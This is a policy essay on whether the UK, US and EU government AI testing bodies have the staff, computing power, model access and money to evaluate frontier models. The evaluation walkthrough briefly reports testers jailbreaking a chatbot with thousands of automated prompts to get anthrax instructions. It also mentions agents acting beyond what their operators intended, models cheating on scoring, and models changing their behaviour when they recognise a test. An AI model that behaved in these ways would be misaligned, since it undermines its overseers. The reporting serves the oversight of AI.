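# Whether government AI safety bodies can turn mandates into real evaluation capacity

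## The government bodies that test AI models, and what they are asked to do

Since late 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models also test them, but they want to sell them too, and the case for a public tester starts from that conflict of interest. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's testing body as prime minister, argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature in The Star, 2026).

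An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that should stop a model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. The main bodies that run evaluations are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a centre in the US Commerce Department, and the European Commission's AI Office. Each has a mandate, meaning the tasks its government has formally given it, but a mandate does not always come with the means to carry it out. When the AI Office gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

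### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind). Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government began with a smaller team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the team would become permanent as AISI, with the job of testing emerging types of AI. The minister compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik in the foreword to AISI's founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

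In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to its entry on the government's main website. The institute's own website still named the old department in October 2026.

The AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before and after release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and researches remedies. Its subjects include hacking, the strength of safeguards, autonomy (whether a model could copy itself or evade control) and the influence of AI on people's views. It also tests whether models will help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

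No law requires companies to take part in AISI's tests. techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology firms, explained that the tests would flag risks rather than certify models as "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still decide whether to release them. This is still the case. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that goodwill does not guarantee AISI access to models before release, reports of incidents, or a response from companies that disagree with its findings.

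In October 2026 the UK government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. AISI depends on companies' goodwill and could lose some of it if the same government starts ordering inspections.

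### The US centre

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Wikipedia's *AI Safety Institute*. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

It has since been renamed twice. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that the new name left out the word "safety". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely cause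 is an executive order from September. Giella's (2026) *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* reports that President Trump used the order to tell federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

The latest renaming seems to have changed little besides the name. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and searches the adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control. It also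 helps industry write voluntary standards. Its tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which has no counterpart at AISI or the AI Office.

Nothing in that list lets the centre compel a company to cooperate, but it can test some models without cooperation. Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test them. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several assessments of Chinese open-weight models.

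### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is backed by the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, but the European Commission set it up before the Act was adopted. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February so that preparations could start immediately. The Office is part of the Commission's department for communication networks, content and technology, rather than a separate agency, and works under that department's annual plan.

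Testing is one of the Office's many tasks. Under the decision, the Office is responsible for developing tools and benchmarks to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating breaches of the rules. It is also responsible for speeding up the use of trustworthy AI, working with start-ups, helping to draft secondary legislation and providing the secretariat for a board of member states. The European Commission's *European AI Office* listed six units in May 2026, one of which had "AI Safety" in its title. Others dealt with robotics, health and innovation policy.

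The Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model either to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm. The Commission can demand access for either purpose and fine a provider that refuses. The article provides for investigations, not routine testing of every new model before release. AISI tries to do that kind of testing but cannot require providers to take part.

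### Other national bodies

The New York Times feature lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. South Korea also has one. Their host organisations range from a university centre to a national security secretariat.

| Country | Launch | Host at founding | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods and safety guidance |
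| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing and safe design |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Risk evaluation, research and policy support |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Safety research, partly through outside institutes |
| France | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | Coordination of existing state laboratories |
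| India | January 2025 (announcement) | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research through a network of universities |
| Australia | November 2025 (announcement); opened 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, monitoring and advice to government |

### One evaluation from start to finish

To test whether a new model could break into a company's computer network, one of these bodies first needs access to the model. The developer might offer the public version or pre-deployment access, which allows testing before public release. It might also supply a safeguards-off version, a copy without the usual refusals and filters, so that these don't hide the model's underlying ability. AISI and the US centre have to negotiate for any of these. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's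 Mythos model for testing. The developer's consent may no longer be enough. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers "and the US Government". The AI Office can require access by formal decision, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that decision to cover the model's weights. Arranging access uses up lawyers' time, goodwill and days before release, and it requires systems secure enough to hold an unreleased model.

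The testers next have to choose a specific threat. "Hacking" is too vague to test, so they have to decide who the attacker is, what that person can already do alone and what the model would add. A state hacking team and a teenager, for example, call for different tests. The American mandate lists cyber, biological and chemical dangers, while the EU rules also cover loss of control and harmful manipulation, both of which AISI studies too. Choosing well requires people who know the threat itself, and they are often intelligence officers or biologists with no background in machine learning.

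Testers then have to turn the threat into a set of scored tasks. For hacking, they build a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which they can measure a model's ability safely. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Dividing the attack into steps lets testers see how far a model got, such as step 20, rather than only that it failed. Biology is harder to test because nobody can let a model make a pathogen. Testers there use written questions, or uplift studies, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and others attempt it without. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for such studies until February 2027. Building tasks takes specialist labour, and the work has to be repeated, because a range that every new model completes can no longer show which model is stronger. Secrecy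 adds to the work, since AISI, according to techUK, keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests.

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed once it can run code, keep notes and try again after an error. In tests of safeguards, elicitation takes the form of an attack. The New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Elicitation takes skilled engineers and a lot of computing power, and there is no clear point at which it is finished. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by eliciting it, but they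 can't prove that it lacks one, because other testers or more time might have brought it out.

Testers then run each task many times, because a model's results vary between attempts. They use software such as Inspect, which AISI built and shares openly. The main expense is computing power, because an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) may work for hours on a single attempt. The test environment must also prevent the agent from acting outside it. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, listed AISI itself among the organisations that reported incidents over the summer in which agents acted beyond what their operators intended.

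After the run, someone has to read the logs, the step-by-step records of what the model did, to find out why it passed or failed. It may have passed by finding the answer online or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the US centre has published research on this kind of cheating. It may have failed because a tool broke or because it refused a task it could do. AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. Experts need many hours to read the logs. Other models can do part of this work, but someone then has to check what they produce.

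The results go to the company and to government. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team (the staff who play the attacker), said that companies try to fix the weaknesses and report back. Ministers need a shorter account. In his September statement, Narayan gave Parliament one AISI finding, that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Turning test logs into a finding like that takes a lot of work by people who understand both the test and the minister's question, and who can judge what must stay unpublished to protect a company's secrets or national security. The AI Office might have to use the same findings to support a fine. The provider would have at least 21 days to respond, so the evidence would have to withstand hostile scrutiny by lawyers.

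### Four measures of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the ability to test the models that matter thoroughly, early and validly enough for the results to be usable. A body can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Coverage is the share of important models that a body tests at all. Deciding which models to count is the hard part. A list of public releases leaves out models that companies use only internally, and the Commons committee named weak controls on internal use as one of the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

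Tests vary in depth. A set of questions put to the public version of a model is a shallow test. Weeks of elicitation on a version without safeguards, with tools and a realistic test environment, go much deeper, and access to the weights or the training process would go deeper still. AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, which limits how deeply they can examine them.

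Timeliness depends mostly on whether the result arrives before release. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but they still came in time to matter because Anthropic had held the model back from the public. Missing the release date matters much more with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

A test result is valid if it means what it seems to mean. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while leaked answers make it look more capable. Even without these problems, a score on a simulated network doesn't show how the model would perform against a network with alert defenders. Validity also depends on the statistical analysis, and NIST AI 800-3, guidance on analyzing test results, advises evaluators to state explicitly the statistical model they rely on.

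A body with a fixed staff has to trade these measures off against each other. Spending another month on one model improves depth and probably validity, but it delays the result and may leave the next model untested. A body can also raise its coverage with little effort by running a shallow test on every model. An announcement that a government has "tested" a model therefore establishes coverage for that model, but not the depth, validity or timeliness of the test.

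## How to tell which shortage limits a public body

A testing body that covers too few models, or reports on them too late, may be short of staff, computing power, access to models or money, and its managers probably feel short of all four. Giving it more of everything is expensive, and giving it more of the wrong thing may achieve nothing. Economists call the shortage that limits output the binding constraint. If access to models is the binding constraint, hiring more testers will not produce more tests.

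Researchers who study state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, have described ways a well-funded programme can fail without any shortage. Anyone diagnosing a failure has to consider these first.

### Too many agreements

The classic case is in Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973; third edition, 1984), which follows a job-creation programme that the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, ran in Oakland, California. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later article about the book, Pressman and Wildavsky mainly blamed its problems on "the complexity of joint action". Many participants had to approve the programme's steps and then keep agreeing.

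Suppose a programme needs 20 clearances and each has a 95% chance of coming through. If the clearances are independent, the chance of getting all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That chance rises to 82% if each clearance has a 99% chance, and falls to 12% if each has a 90% chance. To have a 90% chance of getting all 20, the programme would need a chance of about 99.5% for each one.

AI evaluations need clearances too. To test an unreleased model, a body might need the developer's consent, terms that both sides' lawyers accept, security approval for the computers that will hold it, and a budget holder's signature. The test can fall through even if no one involved opposes it.

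Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities. He concluded that its pessimistic result depends on its assumptions and computations, and that it fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes. He also notes that an earlier critic, Elinor Bowen, had relaxed the independence assumption.

That assumption matters a great deal. If all 20 clearances depend on one thing, such as whether a minister cares about the programme, they succeed or fail together and the overall chance is 95%. Asking again can help just as much. If officials can ask once more after each refusal, with the same 95% chance, each clearance comes through 99.75% of the time and all 20 come through about 95% of the time. Combining the 20 clearances into five joint decisions, each with a 95% chance, raises the overall chance from 36% to 77%.

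The 36% is therefore a poor forecast for any real programme, but the arithmetic is still a useful warning for testing bodies because persistence takes time. After a refusal, officials can usually delay a jobs programme while they ask again. They often can't delay a test that has to finish before a model's release, so a refusal may make the test useless.

### Form without function

An organisation can also have its approvals, staff and budget and still do very little. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes two ways this happens in developing countries. One is isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations. A body copies the outward form of successful institutions elsewhere and gains legitimacy from looking like them, without doing the same work. For example, an education ministry may have the same organisation chart and manuals as one in a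 country where schools work well, even though many of its teachers don't turn up. In 1996, researchers in India found that 48% of teachers were absent in the rural areas they surveyed.

The other is premature load bearing, which means giving a young organisation overly complex tasks, too soon and too often. Mimicry makes this more likely, because sponsors expect a body that looks like a working institution to perform like one.

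Pritchett and colleagues list several tempting responses to failure, including a better policy, more training, a separately run pilot project and more money. They argue that each can leave the organisation as dysfunctional as before. More money is especially tempting when the organisation was copied from one elsewhere, because the design clearly works there.

Their evidence comes from states far weaker than Britain, the United States or the EU. They estimated that the 15 weakest countries would need an average of 672 years, at their current pace, to reach Singapore's level of capability. But mimicry can also happen in a strong state if sponsors reward appearances. A government can announce an AI institute with a director and a budget long before outsiders can tell whether it tests anything well.

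Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying works for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines, and shared testing software like AISI's Inspect may come close to that. They also point out that very different forms of organization can do the same job. Dutch pupils score at or slightly above the average for rich countries, although the Dutch state mostly funds them to attend schools of their choice instead of running one large school service. By the same reasoning, France's institute, which coordinates existing state laboratories, could in principle test models just as well as a body built like AISI.

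The AI Office is the obvious candidate for premature load bearing, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. But staff numbers alone can't show whether the unit is overloaded, because 36 people might cope with a few investigations a year and fail if the Commission opened one on every provider at once.

One way to check for mimicry is to look at what a body gets credit for. Pritchett and colleagues discuss Cash on Delivery aid, in which donors pay only for results that a third party has verified. A government that took this approach to AI testing would judge its institute by the tests it finished and what changed afterwards, and give it no credit for hiring people or signing agreements.

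### Capacity and autonomy

Even a skilled body may do badly if other people control how it works. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) treats capacity and autonomy as separate dimensions. Capacity consists of resources and the staff's professional skill. Autonomy is the freedom to decide how to carry out a task, and it shrinks as politicians issue more numerous and more detailed instructions. In Fukuyama's example, an agency has a lot of autonomy if politicians tell it only to buy an advanced strike fighter, but much less if they also require it to use contractors who will create jobs in particular congressional districts.

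Fukuyama argues that government improves as officials gain autonomy, but only up to a point, after which it gets worse. Officials with too little autonomy follow rules and can't use their judgment, while those with too much start to choose their own goals, as the armed forces of Germany did before the First World War and those of Japan before the Second. The best level depends on capacity, so he would give skilled professionals more freedom and bind incompetent or corrupt officials with more rules. He adds that capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that wants quick results may have to adjust autonomy instead.

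Two different problems can leave a testing body with empty posts, and they look alike from outside. Its budget may be too small, or it may have the money but have to use pay scales and hiring rules that another department sets, in which case a larger budget would not fill the posts. Extra mandates also reduce a body's autonomy. The US centre's work against foreign regulation and the AI Office's work with start-ups compete with testing for managers' attention, if not for the same staff.

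Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) reported mostly critical comments from nine scholars on Fukuyama's scheme. A common complaint was that he concentrated on governments and ignored private actors. That is a serious gap for AI, because private companies hold the models and decide much of what a government can test.

Fukuyama also rejects outputs as a measure of the quality of government, partly because they depend on the surrounding society. Pupils' results, for instance, depend more on family and friends than on what the state puts into schools. He would presumably object to counting completed AI tests for the same reason, since the count would fall if companies refused access or released fewer models. Anyone looking for a binding constraint still needs some measure of output, but the objection matters less to them because the companies' behaviour is one of the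 constraints they might find.

### Four tests for a binding constraint

The method comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving poor countries long lists of reforms, because governments have limited political and administrative capacity and many of the reforms would not address whatever was holding growth back. They proposed a decision tree instead. The analyst first asks whether investment is low because returns are poor, because investors can't keep the returns, or because finance is hard to get, and then looks for more specific causes.

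The limiting shortage differs between countries. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) contrasts Brazil, where capital was expensive, with El Salvador, where businesses had too little incentive to look for new opportunities. Rodrik argues that a better business climate would do little for Brazil because firms there already wanted to invest. The wrong remedy can also do harm. Where a lack of savings limits investment, making firms keener to invest pushes interest rates up further.

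*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the approach into practical advice, including four tests of whether a shortage binds. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, uses the tests to help choose what to fund. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* explains that a shortage binds only if supply is low and demand is strong. A country may have little bank lending because few people want to borrow. Similarly, an institute may use little computing power because it has few models to run.

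**The scarce input is expensive.** *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) gives the example of Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state. Workers there had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than Mexican workers as a whole, but they also earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. Differences in school quality did not explain the gap. If educated workers were what Chiapas lacked most, employers should have been bidding up their wages.

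Prices are a poor guide to shortages when rules distort them, as a ceiling on interest rates does. Economists then estimate a shadow price, roughly what one more unit of the input would be worth. Government pay scales cause the same problem. If an institute can't raise salaries, its shortage of engineers will show up in other ways, such as long vacancies. Access to an unreleased model may have no price in money, so an analyst would have to look at what the body concedes to get it.

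**Relieving the limiting shortage increases output.** If an institute hires 20 people and runs no more tests than before, staff were probably not the constraint. MCC warns that some inputs, such as education, change too slowly for this comparison. Testing bodies have the opposite problem, because they are only about three years old and their budgets, their staff and the models they test have all changed at once. A sudden change in one input is more informative, and the AI Office's new power to demand access is a good one to watch.

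**People try to get round the shortage that limits them.** Firms with unreliable electricity buy generators, for example. The US centre may be testing Chinese open-weight models because it can do so without a company's permission. But it also has orders to study adversaries' systems, so the tests are weak evidence that a lack of permission limits its work.

**Those who need a scarce input least do best.** In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn recounts Hausmann's example of animals in the Sahara. Camels, which need little water, thrive there, while hippos, which need a lot, are scarce. This suggests that water is the binding constraint. Rodrik took the example as a reason to distrust surveys that ask successful firms about their problems, because the firms that survive are those that least need what is scarce. Hahn doubted this, since a camel in a desert would surely still worry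 about water. He suggested distinguishing what limits existing firms from what stops new ones from appearing. For a testing body, that would mean asking staff what slows their tests and looking for kinds of test that nobody runs.

Different shortages should leave different signs:

| Test | If staff bind | If computing power binds | If access binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price | Long vacancies, costly contractors | Queues for machines, runs cut short | Concessions to companies on secrecy or publication |
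| Effect of more supply | More tests some months after hiring | More tests once new machines arrive | More tests after a new agreement or legal power |
| Ways round it | Secondments, outside contracts, AI agents | Borrowed machines or donated cloud credits | Tests of public versions and open-weight models |
| What does best | Automated question sets | Short tests, with few long agent runs | Open-weight tests, with few on safeguards-off versions |

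Several of these signs have other possible causes, so one alone proves little. MCC wants clear and consistent evidence before it calls a constraint binding, and it usually identifies two or three binding constraints. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, draws on more than a decade of such studies and reports that a finance constraint is often hard to disprove. MCC lists access to finance as binding in only 2 of 30 country programmes, against 20 for governance. These findings concern business credit, but a shortage of money is probably also hard to rule out in a public body, because spending more could always ease almost any other shortage a little.

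Rodrik concedes that analysts can never be sure they have found the right constraint, but he defends the method because it makes people state their assumptions. Anyone who wants to double an institute's budget, for example, must believe that a lack of money limits it, and others can then ask for the evidence.

### A worked example

In one quarter, a hypothetical institute has enough staff hours for 6 evaluations, a computing budget that would pay for 10, and access to 4 models from companies. Each evaluation needs all three inputs, so the institute can complete 4, the smallest of the three numbers. The table shows what happens when it gets more of each input.

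| Change | Staff allow | Computing allows | Access allows | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Double the staff | 12 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Double the computing budget | 6 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Double the access | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Double the access and use AI agents | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Doubling the staff adds no evaluations. Doubling access adds only two, because there are then too few staff to test two of the available models. Fixing the shortage that limits a body can therefore make a different shortage the limit, so the original diagnosis no longer applies.

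The last row shows a weakness in the simple calculation, which assumes that one input can't replace another. AI agents can do some of the staff's work, such as reading logs. Suppose that agents take over 40% of the staff hours in each evaluation and raise its computing cost by a quarter. The same staff can then handle 10 evaluations, and the same computing budget covers 8. If the institute has access to 8 models, it completes all 8 evaluations without hiring anyone. If it has access to only 4, it completes 4 with or without agents, because agents can't replace a company's permission. Access to closed models is therefore harder to replace than staff hours.

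The number of evaluations also doesn't show what spare staff time can add. If a body has 4 models to test and enough staff hours for 6 evaluations, its testers could spend 50% more time on each model. The tests would be deeper, but the body would still report only 4.

Time works differently from the other inputs because the delays at each stage add up. Suppose a company offers access five weeks before release. The institute needs one week to agree terms, one to set up secure computers, three to run the tests and one to read the logs. The work takes six weeks, so the result arrives a week after release. Saving a week at any stage would get the result out on time, even at a stage where the institute has plenty of capacity, so no single shortage accounts for the delay.

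Quarterly totals can also hide queues. Staff who can complete 6 evaluations a quarter can complete only 2 a month. If companies offer all 4 of the quarter's models in the same month, staff are the constraint that month, even though access is the constraint over the whole quarter.

The inputs may also affect one another. Companies are probably more willing to share an unreleased model with testers who have found serious flaws before, so hiring good people could eventually improve access. Rodrik makes the general point that fixing one problem can indirectly ease or worsen the others.

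### Defence programmes as a comparison

The testing bodies have a short record, and defence programmes offer a much longer one. Defence ministries also have to judge highly technical products from a few suppliers, who know more about them than the government does. Some ministries have testers who are independent of the officials buying the weapon. The US Congress, for example, created a separate office for operational testing in 1983. Auditors such as the US Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office have examined weapons programmes for decades. Their reports show what happened after a ministry hired engineers, built a test range or ignored a bad result.

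The biggest difference is that a defence ministry is a buyer. It can require data, access and trials in a contract and withhold payment if the supplier doesn't deliver them. AISI and the US centre mostly test products their governments did not order, from companies with plenty of other customers. The AI Office has legal powers but no contract, which puts it closer to a regulator. The defence record is therefore a poor guide to how easily any of these three bodies will get access.

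Weapons also change more slowly than AI models. A fighter aircraft can take more than a decade to develop and then serve for several decades, so a trial that finishes a year late can still lead to repairs. A frontier model may have a successor within months. A missile range can likewise stay useful for many years, while a cyber range loses much of its value once every new model can complete it.

Weapons testers and AI testers also try to answer different questions. Weapons testers mostly want to know whether a product can do what its maker promised, while AI testers often want to know whether a model can do something its maker would prefer it couldn't. A weapons maker has every reason to show its product at its best, so elicitation is a much larger part of AI testing, and defence audits are unlikely to offer much guidance on it.

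Auditors also tend to choose large or troubled programmes, so their reports may make failures seem more common than they are. The reports are probably most useful for understanding problems inside government that depend less on the product, such as hiring under civil service rules, managing contractors and getting officials to act on an unwelcome result.

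## From announced funding to money that can be spent

Supporters of these bodies complain about money more than about any other shortage. Checking this complaint requires knowing how much each body can spend in a year, but announcements seldom give that figure. The announced totals combine several years of funding, include money that ministers had already promised, or cover other bodies as well. A yearly budget is better evidence, but it shows only what a body is allowed to spend. The best evidence is the outturn, the amount the body actually spent. If a body regularly had money left over, something other than funding would have to be limiting its work.

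### Britain

In April 2023 the government promised an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. The next big figure came from the June 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put AISI's share at £240 million, out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The £240 million also appeared in *55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's home department at the time.

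The boost amounted to a small cut in AISI's annual funding. DSIT's (2025) year-by-year plan splits the £240 million into £60 million a year for four years, down from £66 million in 2025-26. The department said this would "maintain current operations", but it won't quite do that if prices rise. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026-27.

| Financial year (from April) | Plan of October 2025 | Later figure |
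|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | £66 million | £69 million |
| 2026-27 | £60 million | £60 million, confirmed in May 2026 |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year | An unknown share of the £120 million announced in October 2026 |

DSIT (2026) recorded a 13% fall from £69 million to £60 million, in line with the spending review. The AI Security Institute still advertises £66 million per financial year on its website.

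Outturn figures would show whether AISI could use all this money, but few are available. When DSIT compared its 2025-26 budgets with the previous year's spending, it gave no figure for AISI, explaining that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". AISI had existed for more than a year by then, so DSIT was presumably referring to a new line in its accounts. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), opens with AISI's tests of more than 30 advanced models and its growth to over 100 technical staff, but neither figure measures spending.

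DSIT raised AISI's 2025-26 budget by £3 million in its supplementary estimate, the revision that departments make late in the financial year. Departments often use this revision to move money away from programmes that won't spend it, and DSIT's plan expressly allowed for that. AISI gained money instead, which suggests that it did not have a large unspent surplus. This indirect evidence is weak, because £3 million is less than 5% of the budget and the department gave no reason for the increase.

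The October 2026 Budget included more than £700 million in new funding for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave AISI's part as "an additional £120 million". The Treasury did not say what period that sum covers, although in the same announcement it promised £10 million "per year" for research on jobs.

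AISI's yearly budget will depend heavily on the period over which it receives the £120 million. If the money comes over the three years left in the existing plan, the budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over five years, the yearly figure would be £84 million, assuming that the £60 million continued. Either figure would be well above anything AISI has had so far. But HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also refers to a new spending review in 2027, which could change the existing £60 million. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office will also make the money harder to follow, because one department's accounts will show the earlier years and another's the later ones.

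AISI can't spend its whole £60 million budget on its own tests. For instance, it has set aside more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. But it also has priority access to public supercomputers funded from other budgets, so the £60 million understates the government's total support.

### The United States

The US centre's funding is reported as either $10 million or $15 million, and both figures are right. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the loan was spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half of it to the appropriation gives $15 million.

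Comparisons with Britain vary for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had about an eighth of the funding of its British counterpart, AISI, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described AISI's funding as almost six times as large. At about $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is $80 million, eight times the $10 million appropriation. AISI's earlier £66 million is $88 million, almost six times $15 million.

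The loan was meant to last only until the end of fiscal 2026. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department replaces it, the centre will have a third less to spend in 2027 than in 2026, even if its appropriation stays flat.

The president's budget request for 2027 would more than replace it, with $27 million for the centre. Of that, $11 million is base funding and $16 million is for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. But the request has no force until Congress appropriates the money. In November 2026, five weeks into the new fiscal year, ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. That figure is consistent with either a flat appropriation or a stopgap law, under which agencies normally continue at the previous year's rate and can't start new programmes.

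An authorization sets up a programme and says how much Congress may later give it, while an appropriation supplies the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act is an authorization that would write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if it became law, Congress could still give the centre only $10 million.

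The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, the figure in his draft Great American AI Act, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that stops bills from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million for the centre. Obernolte gave a different reason for waiting, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

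The centre could also get money from sources other than Congress. The Institute for Progress points to the account of about $1.1 billion that pays for the core work of NIST's laboratories, roughly 70% of which managers can reallocate. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $27 million would take about 2% of that 70%. NIST is itself short of money, so although it could find the extra $17 million, it would have to take it from other laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off investments, and other agencies could pay the centre to run evaluations for them.

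### The European Union

The AI Office's evaluation budget is harder to isolate. The reported €46.5 million covers the whole Office, and it doesn't show how much the safety unit can spend on tests or how much is available in any one year. Dividing it by the 36 evaluation staff gives about €1.3 million each, but that isn't a meaningful measure of evaluation funding per person.

### What an equipped US centre would cost

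In May 2026 the Institute for Progress tried to supply the number that Obernolte lacked. It estimated that a limited US centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. It put the cost of a centre equipped to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan at $84 million a year or more.

The institute estimates that each post costs about $350,000. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. It drew that ratio from NIST's budget.

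It then estimates the cost of each part of the mandate. For the equipped centre, the total is $52 million, made up of $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government, $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the evaluations, and $10.2 million to share results and work on international standards.

The institute then adds managers and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants add a further 10% of the running total, and computing power adds 8%. Applying these rules to the $52 million gives between $74 million and $79 million, so the published rules account for most but not all of the $84 million.

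The table below uses the same method to estimate what smaller budgets would buy. The middle column assumes that the centre spends everything on staff, and the last column uses the institute's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing.

| Yearly budget | Posts, if staff take all the money | Posts, after the allowances |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million (with half the loan) | 43 | 33 |
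| $20 million (AI Security and Innovation Act) | 57 | 44 |
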